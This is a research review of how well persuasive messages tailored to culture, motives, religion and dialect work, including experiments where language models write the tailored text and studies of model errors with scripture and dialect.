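A much larger literature studies messages fitted to what people want or value, which depends on more than their culture. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 5,251 effect sizes from 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. The messages included appeals to individualist or collectivist values, arguments recast in terms of a political group's morals, and appeals to personal goals. For example, an appeal for volunteers might emphasise meeting people when the audience wants company, and the good of society when the audience has altruistic goals.

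Matching increased persuasion, with an average effect of r = 0.20 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22). Other kinds of matching usually had average effects below 0.10. *Does tailoring matter?*, a meta-analysis of 57 studies of printed health material tailored to the individual reader, found an average effect of 0.074.

| Meta-analysis | What the message was fitted to | Average r | Approximate gain in points |
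|---|---|---|---|
| Hornikx and O'Keefe, re-analysed by O'Keefe and Hoeken | Cultural values, mostly in advertising | 0.073 | 3.7 |
| *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication* | An ethnic group's culture | 0.120 | 6.0 |
| *Does tailoring matter?* | Facts about an individual | 0.074 | 3.7 |
| Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues | Motives, including cultural values | 0.20 | 10.2 |

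The last column assumes a standard deviation of 25 points throughout. This is crude because the studies measured different things, and some measured behaviour rather than attitudes. The two estimates of cultural tailoring are independent, however. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues checked five reviews of the subject and found that the advertising review shared no articles with the cancer review.

Matching to motives looks nearly three times as powerful as matching to culture, but some of that difference comes from how researchers ran the experiments. The effects of matching to motives were larger when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives. They were also larger when researchers created a motive, for instance by prompting participants to think about a goal, than when they measured one people already had. A campaigner in Lucknow can't prompt the audience before delivering a message.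 Prompting is also a doubtful substitute for culture, since it produced the opposite of the national pattern in the experiments that Ng and colleagues discuss.

An experiment with 1,101 people did include a neutral message, so it could test how much of the difference between matched and mismatched messages is a penalty for the wrong message. It promoted a non-profit organisation through appeals to people's political orientation, and the matched and mismatched versions each had an effect compared with the neutral one. The averages in the table therefore probably combine a gain from fitting the audience with a loss from offending it or failing to interest it.

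### When a language model does the fitting

Language models make it easy to write a separate message for every audience, so even a gain of 3 or 4 points could be worth having. Researchers disagree about whether tailoring produces such a gain. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to people's personalities or values can be more persuasive than generic ones, but that several large studies found little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

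Personalisation added 0.43 points in the British chatbot experiments, about a ninth of the 3.7 points from printed health material. One reason may be that a chatbot with generic instructions still answers each person's objections, while a generic leaflet gives every reader the same text. If so, cultural tailoring may also add less in a conversation than it did on a poster, particularly when the user mentions their faith or family without being asked.

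Crabtree and colleagues tested value-matched conversations in November 2024. They assigned 2,877 American adults either to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. Everyone first completed a questionnaire on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The model then argued from the concerns that mattered most to each person. It might cite medical associations and military leaders to someone who valued authority, or religious teachings about the sanctity of human life to someone who valued purity.

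After about six exchanges, the conversation group felt about 4 points warmer towards transgender people than the control group did, on a 0 to 100 scale and after adjustment for starting attitudes. A week later, the adjusted difference was below 2 points and could have been due to chance. More people dropped out of the conversation group (12.2%, against 1.5% of the control group), but the immediate effect remained after several corrections for this.

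Those 4 points measure the persuasive effect of the whole conversation, including any gain from tailoring. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that without a group who had a generic conversation, they can't separate the effect of moral matching from the effect of discussing the subject at all. They looked for indirect evidence in the transcripts and found that attitudes changed more in conversations that were closer to the participant's moral concerns. But participants help shape the conversation, so someone who is already open to persuasion may talk more freely about their values and give the model more to match.

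The British levers study did compare moral reframing with a plain instruction to persuade, and the plain instruction was more persuasive. But its models had no questionnaire answers to work from, so the result doesn't settle whether matching would help a model with detailed information about its audience.

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, compared fitted and generic counterspeech (replies that challenge a hateful or abusive comment) from the same model. They had Llama 2 13B, an older open model, answer 128 toxic comments from American political communities on Reddit, each under 36 set-ups. In some set-ups, they gave the model the preceding messages in the thread or the commenter's earlier posts. In others, they trained it further, either on examples of counterspeech or on conversations from the communities.

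Participants on Mechanical Turk then rated replies from seven of the set-ups. Those with only light additions to the prompt, combining the conversation with the user's history, were rated more persuasive than the generic version. Several more elaborate set-ups scored lower. Because the light versions used the same model without further training, the improvement probably comes from the context.

Of these methods, training on the communities' own conversations is the closest to cultural tailoring, because it teaches the model how a group talks. By automatic measures, it made replies more relevant and varied but also more toxic. A model that learns to talk like an abusive community also learns some of its abuse, which makes the model's replies less suitable as responses to that abuse.

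A more basic limit of the ratings is that participants judged whether a reply would persuade somebody else, and nobody measured whether the person who wrote the toxic comment changed. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies tailored to the hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a similar mismatch in conversations about charitable giving, where changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

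Of the experiments with AI-made messages, the Hindi video trial by Rani and colleagues comes closest to isolating how much cultural fit adds to a message's effect on beliefs. A familiar-looking presenter added about 3 points, close to the 3.7 from advertising. But the change was superficial, and the other presenter looked foreign, so the trial has the same weakness as the Korean and American advertisements.

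## Whether religious language and symbols add persuasive force

In experiments so far, religious messages have moved political attitudes by an average of about 1 point on a 0 to 100 scale, which could be due to chance. These results do not support the idea that religious appeals add more than the 3 or 4 points typical of cultural tailoring, even though a believer may give more weight to a verse of scripture than to a proverb or a familiar-looking presenter.

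### Why religious appeals might persuade more

*The effects of religious messages and endorsements on political attitudes* (Sarkar and Coppock, 2026) reviews several reasons why scholars expect religious appeals to be powerful. One is divine authority. A leaflet relies on a mother's trust in the health ministry, while a preacher can tell her what God requires and what reward or punishment may follow. Another is that worldly evidence can't refute many religious claims. A clinical trial could refute the claim that a vaccine works, but not the claim that God wants parents to protect their daughters.

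Group identity may also make religious language more persuasive. When an imam asks a congregation to welcome refugees, the listeners know that everyone else in the mosque has heard the same request, which may make welcoming refugees feel like the proper thing for a Muslim to do. Familiarity could help too, because a Christian who has known the parable of the Good Samaritan since childhood needs only a mention of it to recall the lesson.

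Identity and familiarity should matter most to people who share the faith, and divine authority to the most devout. But many religious messages also contain moral arguments that appeal to outsiders, such as the duty to help a stranger in need. If people are persuaded by those arguments, a secular version of the message should work about as well, and atheists should respond about as much as believers.

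A common model of how people answer survey questions helps to separate these explanations. People call to mind the considerations that bear on the question and average them, giving more weight to some than to others:

attitude = sum of (weight × consideration) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose a father's existing thoughts about a vaccine average 30 out of 100 and have a total weight of 3. He then hears a new argument that scores 80. If it comes from a doctor, he gives it a weight of 1, and his support rises to 42.5. If it comes from the Quran, he gives it a weight of 2, and his support rises to 50. The religious argument raises his support by 20 points compared with no message, but the religious source adds only 7.5 of those points, since the doctor's version would have raised it by 12.5.

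Those 7.5 points are the tailoring gain, and only a comparison with a similar secular message can measure it.

### The re-analysis of 43 studies

Sarkar and Coppock looked for experiments that randomly assigned people to a religious message aimed at a particular political attitude, such as support for refugees or for action on climate change. They spent ten months collecting the original data and obtained it for 43 studies from 26 papers. They then converted every outcome to the same scale and analysed all the studies the same way.

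Working from the original data made it possible to calculate 38 of the 124 estimates, which the papers had left out. Including these results guards against researchers' tendency to report their most striking findings. Of the papers' abstracts, 64% claimed a positive effect and 46% claimed that the effect differed between groups of people.

The studies provided 58 estimates of three quantities. The table gives averages in points on a 0 to 100 scale, with standard errors in brackets. The true average probably lies within two standard errors of the one shown.

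| Comparison | Estimates | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Significantly positive | Significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message against no message or an unrelated one | 36 | 1.1 (0.8) | 3.6 | 8 | 1 |
| Religious message against a similar secular one | 14 | 0.9 (1.0) | 2.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Endorsement by a religious leader against no such endorsement | 8 | 1.0 (1.3) | 2.8 | 2 | 0 |

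All three averages are compatible with zero. In the secular comparison, the average gain from religious wording is probably between −1 and 3 points, and none of the 14 estimates remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Religious wording also did worse than cultural tailoring in advertising, adding 0.03 standard deviations (standard error 0.03) compared with 0.146 for advertisements fitted to cultural values. This comparison is a little unfair to religious appeals, because some of the studies included people of other faiths or none. But in the six studies that allow members of the faith to be examined separately, the gain among them was also close to zero.

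Neither affiliation nor religiosity predicted how people responded. Sarkar and Coppock compared members of a faith with non-members 22 times and found two significant differences, neither of which remained significant after correction. They compared more and less religious members 44 times and found one significant difference. On average, each of these groups moved by about 1 point. If anything, endorsements by religious leaders worked less well among the more religious, by 2.9 points with a standard error of 1.3, though that estimate comes from only six studies.

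These results fit Coppock's own theory of parallel persuasion, and he and Sarkar have published their data so others can check them. The results are strong evidence against religious language having a large general advantage among believers, but weaker evidence against a modest one. The estimated difference between members and non-members in the effect of religious versus secular wording is almost zero, but the margin of error is nearly 5 points either way.

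The religious and secular messages sometimes differed in more than their use of religion. In Nigeria, Cheeseman and Peiffer compared two appeals against corruption. The religious one quoted an archbishop and an imam on the duty to fight it, while the secular one gave figures on bribes and stolen public money. The religious appeal did 1.6 points better, which could be chance. Even a larger difference would have been little evidence that religious language persuades, because the two messages gave people different reasons to oppose corruption.

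McDaniel and Miller came closer to changing only the source. Americans read a mock news report of a speech praising hard work that attributed the same sayings to either the Bible or Thomas Jefferson. The Bible version did 3.7 points worse, the only significantly negative result of the 14. The loss was 7.5 points among non-Christians and 1.2 among Christians, so citing scripture may have put off readers who did not share the faith.

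Margolis tested two versions of a radio advertisement that asked for the same immigration reforms. One presented the speakers as pastors and appealed to Christ and biblical values. As supporters of religious appeals would expect, it did 14.4 points better than the secular version among born-again Christians and 5.0 points better among everyone else. However, the study included only 147 born-again Christians, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

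### Hindu scripture in India

The only Hindu message in the re-analysis comes from Chauchard and Badrinathan (2025), in *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation*. They recruited 1,600 Hindus in India through an online panel in 2021 and showed them screenshots of a WhatsApp group. In one conversation, a user claimed that Muslims were deliberately spreading the coronavirus and another user corrected the claim. In the standard correction, the second user said that there was no proof and that the virus infects people regardless of religion or caste. The religious version added Hindu imagery and a verse from the Mahabharata, a Hindu epic, praising people who do not slander others. A control group read a chat on a neutral topic such as sport. All participants then judged whether a list of headlines was true.

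Chauchard and Badrinathan found that the correction with a religious message reduced belief in conspiracy theories more than the standard one did. Unlike the standard correction, it also made people more sceptical of false stories that nobody in the chat had corrected.

Sarkar and Coppock used a narrower outcome, the four headlines that blamed an outside group for the virus. On these, the religious correction outperformed the control chat by 11.1 points and the standard correction by 2.9 points (standard error 2.5). The standard correction therefore produced about three-quarters of the religious correction's effect. Scripture may not explain all of the remaining 2.9 points, because the religious version was also longer and gave a moral reason not to spread rumours.

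The religious message did not help against medical misinformation, such as the claim that homeopathy cures COVID-19, unless the chat also had a Hindu or party-political group name and the user stressed checking facts before posting. Even then, it was not significantly better than the standard correction. Chauchard and Badrinathan suggest that beliefs about traditional remedies are older and harder to change than pandemic rumours. The fit between verse and claim may also matter, since a verse against slander bears directly on a rumour about Muslims, while a general call for truthfulness doesn't address which medicines work.

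The most religious participants judged about 4.5 of 12 headlines correctly, compared with about 9 for the least religious. But the corrections worked about equally well at every level of religiosity. Religiosity may therefore be a good predictor of what people believe without being much help in predicting which message will change their minds.

### Quranic arguments in Egypt

Masoud, Jamal and Nugent tested four arguments in Egypt, each in two versions. One version quoted a verse of the Quran with an interpretation, and the other cited scientific research. The table gives the effects Sarkar and Coppock calculated, in points towards the position argued for. Each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points.

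| Argument | Quranic version against no message | Quranic version against scientific version |
|---|---|---|
| Women may serve as president or prime minister | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| Women should not hold such offices | −3.6 | −1.3 |
| The government should cap wages | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| The government should not cap wages | −2.4 | −0.5 |

The argument for women's leadership relied on a verse describing believing men and women as protectors of one another. This is one of the best results for a religious appeal in the re-analysis, and unlike in India, most of the effect disappeared without the religious source. But the other three arguments also addressed Egyptians and quoted the Quran, and none had a detectable effect. Across all four arguments, the religious versions outperformed the scientific ones by an average of about 2 points.

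Among Muslims who always attended Friday prayers, the Quranic argument for women's leadership did 2.4 points better than the scientific one, compared with 10.7 points among those who attended less often. That difference could be chance, but it runs against the theory that the most devout respond most to religious arguments. Perhaps regular worshippers already know the verse and have decided what it means.

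### What the large spread allows

The 36 estimates of religious messages against no message run from −14 to +31 points. Both extremes come from small American samples, so the range is weak evidence that religion is powerful in some places and harmful in others. The +31 estimate, which has a standard error of about 10 points, comes from 50 people who read either nothing or a mock news article in which a Methodist leader backed immigration reform and quoted Leviticus. Among 175 people in the Catholic version of the same experiment, the effect was 0.1.

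The −14 comes from a 152-person test of a fictional presidential address about sending aid to Moldova after severe fires. People who read that God had blessed America with the means to help were less supportive of an active American role in the world. The same religious language had an effect of −1 in a similar address about a political crisis in Moldova.

Estimates from small samples vary widely even when the true effect is the same everywhere. After allowing for this, Sarkar and Coppock estimate that the true effects of religious messages have a standard deviation of 3.6 points when compared with no message and 2.4 points when compared with a secular message. A rough calculation from the 2.4 figure suggests that the true gain from religious wording in a new study could be between about −4 and 6 points, and that the secular version would be more persuasive about one time in three. The 2.4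 figure has a standard error of 2.3, so the gain may vary much less than this range suggests.

Differences between countries don't clearly explain why the results vary. The four Egyptian arguments had quite different results within a single country, and studies in different countries usually used different messages. Rahmani and colleagues had a Muslim teacher argue in Tanzania that women may hold political office, and found no detectable effect in three samples of up to 1,931 people. The contrast with Egypt may come from the message rather than the country, because the Tanzanian teacher relied largely on the national constitution, while the Egyptian message quoted a verse.

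A strong result from Nigeria is hard to interpret for another reason. Blair and colleagues played one of two recordings to 1,366 people in Borno State. In one, a well-known Muslim cleric quoted the Quran and asked listeners to accept repentant former members of Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group. The other, used as a control, was about hygiene. Willingness to let a former fighter live in the community was 10.2 points higher among those who heard the cleric. The study didn't test a secular appeal for forgiveness, so it is unclear whether the cleric, the Quran or the argument itself made the difference.

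Sarkar and Coppock say they do not know why effects vary. They tried three explanations after seeing the results. Messages that resembled real religious communication were 3.4 points more effective than others (standard error 1.5). Messages about tolerance did 4.1 points better than others, but this could be chance, and a stronger emphasis on religious foundations made no difference. The first result is worth testing properly, because many of the experiments used a paragraph of text that did not resemble a sermon.

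The evidence also covers few places and faiths. Of the 43 studies, 22 took place in the United States and tested Christian messages. Another 15 took place in sub-Saharan Africa, five in the Middle East and North Africa, and one in India. None took place in Europe or South America, and none tested a Buddhist, Jewish or Sikh message.

### From sermons and leaflets to chatbots

All of these outcomes were political attitudes. A religious argument might do more to change what people eat, whom they marry or whether they vaccinate a child, because many believers expect their faith to guide these choices. It may also affect behaviour differently from attitudes. Condra, Isaqzadeh and Linardi found that a religious endorsement raised charitable donations by 38 points, far more than any endorsement in the re-analysis changed attitudes, but this is only one result.

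People wrote the messages in these experiments, and most participants received one short message once. A chatbot could ask which texts a user accepts, choose a verse from them, and answer an objection about its meaning. That might make religious arguments more effective. But the conversation would also give the user more chances to notice a misquotation, and scripture may carry less authority when quoted by a machine than by a cleric.

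Some believers seem comfortable discussing religion with a model. *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) reports interviews with Hindu users. One man described AI as a "loophole" that let him ask religious questions without social judgement. A woman used it to connect religious teachings to everyday situations but did not treat it as a replacement for scripture or teachers. If many users resemble them, people might tell a chatbot about doubts they would not share with a priest. The interviews did not test whether the chatbot's answers changed anyone's beliefs.

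### Religious images and symbols

Advertisers have studied religious symbols more than political scientists have. *How Effective is the Use of Religious Appeals in Advertising?* (Çam, Çelik and colleagues, 2024) combined 35 studies with a total of 7,983 participants. Religious appeals improved attitudes and overall persuasion but had no significant effect on what people intended to do. The type of symbol and the viewer's gender both affected the results. Symbols can also backfire, as in a field experiment where a Christian symbol lowered Millennials' opinion of a service provider's quality.

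These findings support the use of religious cues more than the political findings do, perhaps because the tasks differ. A cross on a plumber's van may suggest to new customers that the plumber is honest, but a voter who already has views on immigration learns less from a cross on a leaflet.

In the WhatsApp experiment in India, the religious correction always combined Hindu imagery with a verse, so the results don't show what the images add. Separating their effects would require a group that saw only the verse.

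Studies of AI-generated religious images have measured things other than persuasion. *Synthetic Sacredness* (2026) showed focus groups biblical scenes by human artists and by AI, without telling them which were which. The AI images often produced a stronger immediate emotional response, but their impact was limited. *Seeing The Words* (2025) used automated measures to compare AI-generated biblical scenes with well-known paintings of the same passages. In the Hindu interviews, users did not regard AI images of deities as mere artistic variations, which suggests that a mistake in a sacred image could matter more to them than one in an ordinary illustration.

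A limited search found no experiment measuring whether AI-generated religious images change viewers' beliefs or behaviour. People already use such images at scale. Insights' *Why are there so many AI images of Jesus on social media?* describes their spread on Facebook and cites research by Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein that links some of them to scams. Scammers may want only clicks, so heavy sharing is poor evidence that the images persuade viewers.

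### How models respond to questions of faith

The most detailed evidence on models and religion concerns which faiths the models favour. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, researchers told 20 models that a user had belonged to one faith for life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. They tested every ordered pair of 14 categories, including atheism and agnosticism, which gave 182 pairs and 3,640 replies. Because each pair appears in both directions, a Catholic drawn to Buddhism can be compared with a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism.

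A model judge scored the replies for encouragement from 1 to 7, and for each faith the researchers calculated:

directional preference = mean score for joining − mean score for leaving

A model that treated every move alike would score zero for every faith, but none of the 20 models did. On average across the models, Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism had the most positive scores, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the most negative. The odds that a model encouraged someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it encouraged someone to join were 67% lower.

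The averages hide disagreements between models. Buddhism came out as neutral overall because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and others disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, while the rest tended to encourage it. The researchers suspect that the training each company adds after the initial stage explains much of the difference, since models that learn from similar text would otherwise be more alike.

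An uneven score can be fair. Some religions do not seek converts, and people who leave some communities can lose their families. In reply to a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned failed prophecies and the psychological harm that former members report. A user might be glad to know both, even if the model would not raise similar problems with other faiths.

One of the researchers also looked for standard persuasion techniques in 28 of the replies. Appeals to consistency or commitment appeared in 23, for example by presenting the new faith as a natural continuation of the old one. Appeals to authority appeared in 17, and appeals to what other people do appeared in 9. The study did not test whether these techniques persuaded anyone. It also used a single English question with no follow-up, while someone considering conversion might return to the subject for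 months.

When users don't mention religion, models rarely do either. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), a companion study, asked models everyday questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and ethics, and rated the religious relevance of their answers at an average of 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that American adults thought religion belonged in 45% to 59% of answers, depending on the topic, while models mentioned it in 5% to 16%. On this evidence, a model is unlikely to quote scripture to a user who asks a secular question. The risk is greater when a user mentions their faith or an operator instructs the model to appeal to it.

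The closest evidence on how people respond is about morality. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations changed how people judged the actions in four moral stories, and that the change lasted 14 days. Moral judgements are closer to faith than opinions on wage caps are, so a chatbot could plausibly also influence religious commitments. However, the study's chatbot did not use religious language, and nobody has yet compared its arguments with versions drawn from the participants' own scriptures.

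## How well models write for a particular language, subculture or faith

Before a model can appeal to a group's own scriptures or idiom, it has to write text that members would accept as theirs. Models often use the right names, foods and phrases, but in ways members find wrong. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so current ones may make fewer mistakes.

### What members of a group notice

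Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, tested AI-made stories about living with diabetes in five African communities: the Hausa in Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, the AmaXhosa in South Africa and the Xichangana in Mozambique. Seven models wrote a total of 199 short stories, and an image model illustrated them. Nineteen community members scored the stories from 0 to 100 for cultural fit and marked the words and parts of images that had influenced them.

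The raters objected to eight kinds of fault. Some stories replaced a local detail with one from elsewhere, broke a social norm or left out something a member of the group would expect. Others forced in a cultural reference, mixed up styles of speech or had pictures that contradicted the text. Still others contained stereotypes or invented details. Several of these faults can occur in a story full of recognisable local references, so counting references is a poor way to measure fit.

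The stories were in English or Portuguese, the languages these communities use for formal writing, so the results don't show how well models write in Hausa or Luo. Translation can also lose wordplay. A slogan calling the HPV vaccine "a shot in the arm" for a girl's future is a pun in English, but a word-for-word Hindi version would describe only an injection.

In *DIWALI* (2025), five people rated how well models adapted text to Indian culture. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 2.68 on a six-point scale. It is a small open model, so the result is weak evidence of what the leading models can do.

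### Dialect and slang

Text in a dialect can sound wrong to speakers of that dialect even when every feature in it is documented. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) examined systems that rewrite standard American English using an atlas of grammatical features from different varieties of English. One system turned a question about tidying a linen closet into Irish English that began "Thou have any tips". Irish annotators called "thou" archaic. The system also kept "linen closet", where Oh and colleagues' version has "hot press".

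Native linguists judged which features people use today and which a model should use in its replies. Depending on the dialect, they rejected up to 90% of the atlas's features for models. For example, all the linguists agreed that people often use "like" as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", and that a model should not. Text that reproduces how people talk can therefore still seem wrong coming from a machine.

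Adding more dialect features does not necessarily make a text more recognisable as a particular variety of English. In *DiaLLM* (2026), the training method that produced the most dialect features was not the one whose text a separate classifier most often recognised as Indian or Australian English. Some features occur in several varieties, so a text can contain many of them without sounding like any one variety.

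Slang also depends on what people want to talk about. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compared 58,197 slang usages generated by GPT-4o and Llama 3 with entries in the Online Slang Dictionary. People coined new words about as often as they gave old words new meanings, while the models mostly coined new words. Sex, money and swearing were prominent in the human slang, whereas GPT-4o's was about energy, laughter and surprise. Wu and Sun suspect that GPT-4o's slang is more cheerful because models are trained to avoid offence. They asked the models for new slang, so their results don't show how well models use existing slang.

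Slang also goes out of date. A model learns from text written before its training ended, including old posts by people who may no longer use the same expressions. A campaign aimed at teenagers would need new ratings from teenagers, even if an earlier group had approved the same model's style.

### Misquoted scripture and disputed doctrine

Errors in quoting scripture are more serious than outdated slang, because a believer may act on an invented verse or stop trusting the rest of the message. Most research on this problem concerns Islam. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier research in which some models, particularly open-source ones, made up Quranic verses to justify their answers.

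*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that models often cited a hadith, a report of what the Prophet said or did, without the book or number needed to check it. They also attributed claims to unnamed scholars and presented disputed rulings with too much confidence. These less obvious faults were considerably more common than outright fabrication. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can also confuse weak hadiths with well-authenticated ones. A local imam would probably notice such errors, though a lay reader might not.

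In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) compared essays on 50 Islamic topics by GPT-4o and two systems built for Muslim users, Ansari AI and Fanar. A model judge with tools for looking up verses scored the essays' use of sources from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 3.38, Ansari 3.32 and Fanar 1.82. Ansari scored no higher than GPT-4o even though it can retrieve passages from the Quran and hadith. In side-by-side comparisons, however, a second automated judge preferred Ansari to GPT-4o on Islamic accuracy. Mushtaq and colleagues call for panels of three to five scholars from different schools and regions, who might settle such disagreements between judges or show that they reflect real differences in doctrine.

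Even a correct quotation can apply to only part of a community. The Shafi'i school of Islamic law permits shellfish, while the Hanafi school forbids much of it, so a nutrition leaflet telling "Muslims" that prawns are allowed would be wrong for some of its readers. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tests models on several Islamic legal traditions spanning 1,200 years. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of made-up content, at about 19% of answers, and a middle group that included Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates between 27% and 38%. When the models lacked information about a legal condition, they tended to make up a plausible one instead of indicating uncertainty.

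### How a stated religion or gender changes the text

A user often gives a model only a label, such as "Hindu client", and the model has to guess what the label implies. Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for short emails from a financial adviser to a client, recommending global stocks, a house or life insurance. The adviser and the client were each described as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or given no stated religion. Three researchers each ran every prompt, producing 432 emails.

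Only 12% to 18% of the emails had no religious framing, depending on the model and the subject. Those figures include emails from prompts that mentioned no religion, which were always neutral. Excluding those emails, the overall share is about 10%. The emails almost always appealed to a religion that adviser and client shared. When only the adviser had a religion, the models usually treated the client as a fellow believer (in 21 of the 27 combinations of religion, subject and model).

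The emails' tone and content changed with the client's faith. Emails to Muslims and Hindus were more deferential ("you may wish to consider"), while those to Christians and clients of no stated religion were more direct ("you should"). Fifty-eight emails quoted or referred to scripture. The models used Islamic terms such as "halal" more often and more fluently than Hindu ones such as "Grihastha", the householder stage of life. They also steered Muslim clients towards Sharia-compliant investments, which not every Muslim wants.

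Khan and colleagues call all this bias, though it is understandable that a model would use two people's religions when the prompt mentions almost nothing else. Imposing the adviser's faith on a client is harder to excuse. Khan and colleagues classified the emails themselves, partly with ChatGPT, and did not ask believers whether the emails seemed natural or patronising, so the study shows that the models adapt readily but not whether they do it well.

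Gender has a similar effect. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* compared messages generated from pairs of requests that differed only in whether they described the recipient as male or female. One pair requested a message asking a co-worker to swap lunch shifts. In English, all 13 models wrote warmer, more polite and more emotional messages to women, and more direct ones to men. A language model scored the messages, and human annotators saw the same pattern in a sample from Llama 3.3.

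The researchers tested only GPT-5 mini in 15 other languages and found much the same pattern. The size of the gap between men and women was unrelated to how unequal the sexes are in countries where people speak the language, so the model may be applying one stereotype everywhere instead of following local custom. But the researchers wrote every request in English and changed only the language of the reply, which could have carried English habits into the replies. They also acknowledge that their categories of persuasive style come from Western theory.

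### Advertisements for Somali American teenagers

Members of a community can correct a model's mistakes before the audience sees them. Simenec, Ibrahim and Ferguson (2026), in *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads*, took this approach with one-minute video advertisements for an online programme about nutrition and food advertising. ChatGPT drafted the scripts, and the video editor CapCut provided AI production tools. Five Somali Americans, including two teenage advisers, helped review the scripts and choose the characters' skin tone, voices and clothing. The work took two months, and each teenager received $50 for about two hours of advice.

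The researchers then randomly assigned 230 Somali Americans aged 11 to 19 in Minnesota to a culturally tailored advertisement or a "typical" one. Each type had separate versions for younger and older teenagers. The tailored advertisements scored about 0.2 points higher for personal relevance on a five-point scale and 0.7 higher for liking on a nine-point scale. Intention to use the programme was 0.4 higher on a seven-point scale, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Tailoring did not increase the number of thoughts participants wrote down about the advertisement, and the researchers did not check whether anyone used the programme.

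The study compared tailored advertisements with untailored ones, but the two types also differed in other ways. The researchers modelled the untailored advertisements on what Somali American teenagers said they usually saw online, including exaggerated claims. They designed the tailored ones to offer evidence and encouragement, which teenagers of any background might prefer. Some of the gain probably came from better advertising rather than cultural fit.

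Tailoring increased intentions more among teenagers who identified more strongly as Somali, which suggests that culture mattered. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results, and nearly everyone identified strongly, with an average of 3.84 out of 4. The study also can't show how well ChatGPT would have done alone, because it did not include a version without the insiders' corrections.

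### How to rate authenticity

A good test would start with raters from the group. Ochieng and colleagues required their raters to identify with the community, have lived in its region and regularly use its language. The raters practised on 20 stories over a week and discussed their disagreements before the main task. Together, raters also need to reflect the divisions that matter to the text, such as age, region or denomination. For Nigerian English, Oh and colleagues consulted one Yoruba, one Igbo and one Hausa annotator.

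The raters should score the model's texts alongside texts members wrote to the same brief and length, without knowing which is which. Ochieng and colleagues had no stories by members, so a score of 60 could mean that the story was poor or that the raters were strict with everyone.

Hiding authorship matters because labels affect judgement. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared a human translator's Cockney text with GPT-4's. When the labels were correct, AI evaluators judged the GPT-4 version more authentic in only 9 of 39 cases. After the researchers swapped the labels, one model called the human text "nearly incomprehensible", and another praised the GPT-4 version as more natural. The labels influenced human evaluators less, but still shifted their choices by 11.6 percentage points.

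Researchers should then report the results for each subgroup, because an average can hide disagreement within a community. In this invented example, half the raters are young people in cities and half are older people in villages.

| Invented example | Texts by members | Texts by the model | Model's shortfall | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | 80 | 62 | 18 | 0.45 |
| Young, urban | 78 | 76 | 2 | 0.80 |
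| Older, rural | 82 | 48 | 34 | 0.75 |

The model writes well for one half of the community and badly for the other, and raters within each half largely agree with one another. The overall figures combine the two halves, which makes the model look mediocre and the raters look careless.

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, which reach 1 when raters agree perfectly. A low figure can mean that the instructions were unclear, that the raters' expectations really differed, or that the texts were so similar in quality that there was little variation for raters to agree on. Discussing the stories that divided the raters can help distinguish these explanations, and Ochieng and colleagues devoted one of their three group discussions in each community to those stories. Replacing the raters with a model judge would be risky, since the model judges scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45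 points higher than the community's members did.

Quotations need a separate check against the source text, because believers who don't know it by heart could give a high authenticity score to an invented verse in convincing scriptural language.

### Why authentic text may not persuade

The most direct evidence comes from *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025), a US study of 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One AI agent offered answers in standard American English and another in the participant's own variety. GPT-4 wrote the agents' phrases in advance, and the researchers kept only those that at least four of five checkers recognised as the intended variety.

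The phrases passed that test but did not make people rely on the agent more. Speakers of African American English accepted slightly fewer suggestions (by 0.12 standard deviations) from the agent that used their dialect, and trusted that agent less. Speakers of queer slang felt more of a personal presence from the agent that used their slang, but found that agent more frustrating and were no more likely to accept its answers.

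The comments help explain why. One participant enjoyed "being called diva", and others said the agent sounded like them. Some thought it was mocking their community, or objected to an AI using Black speech at all. Others found the language genuine but out of place in a factual task. Asking checkers to identify a dialect doesn't test whether they think an AI should use it, or when.

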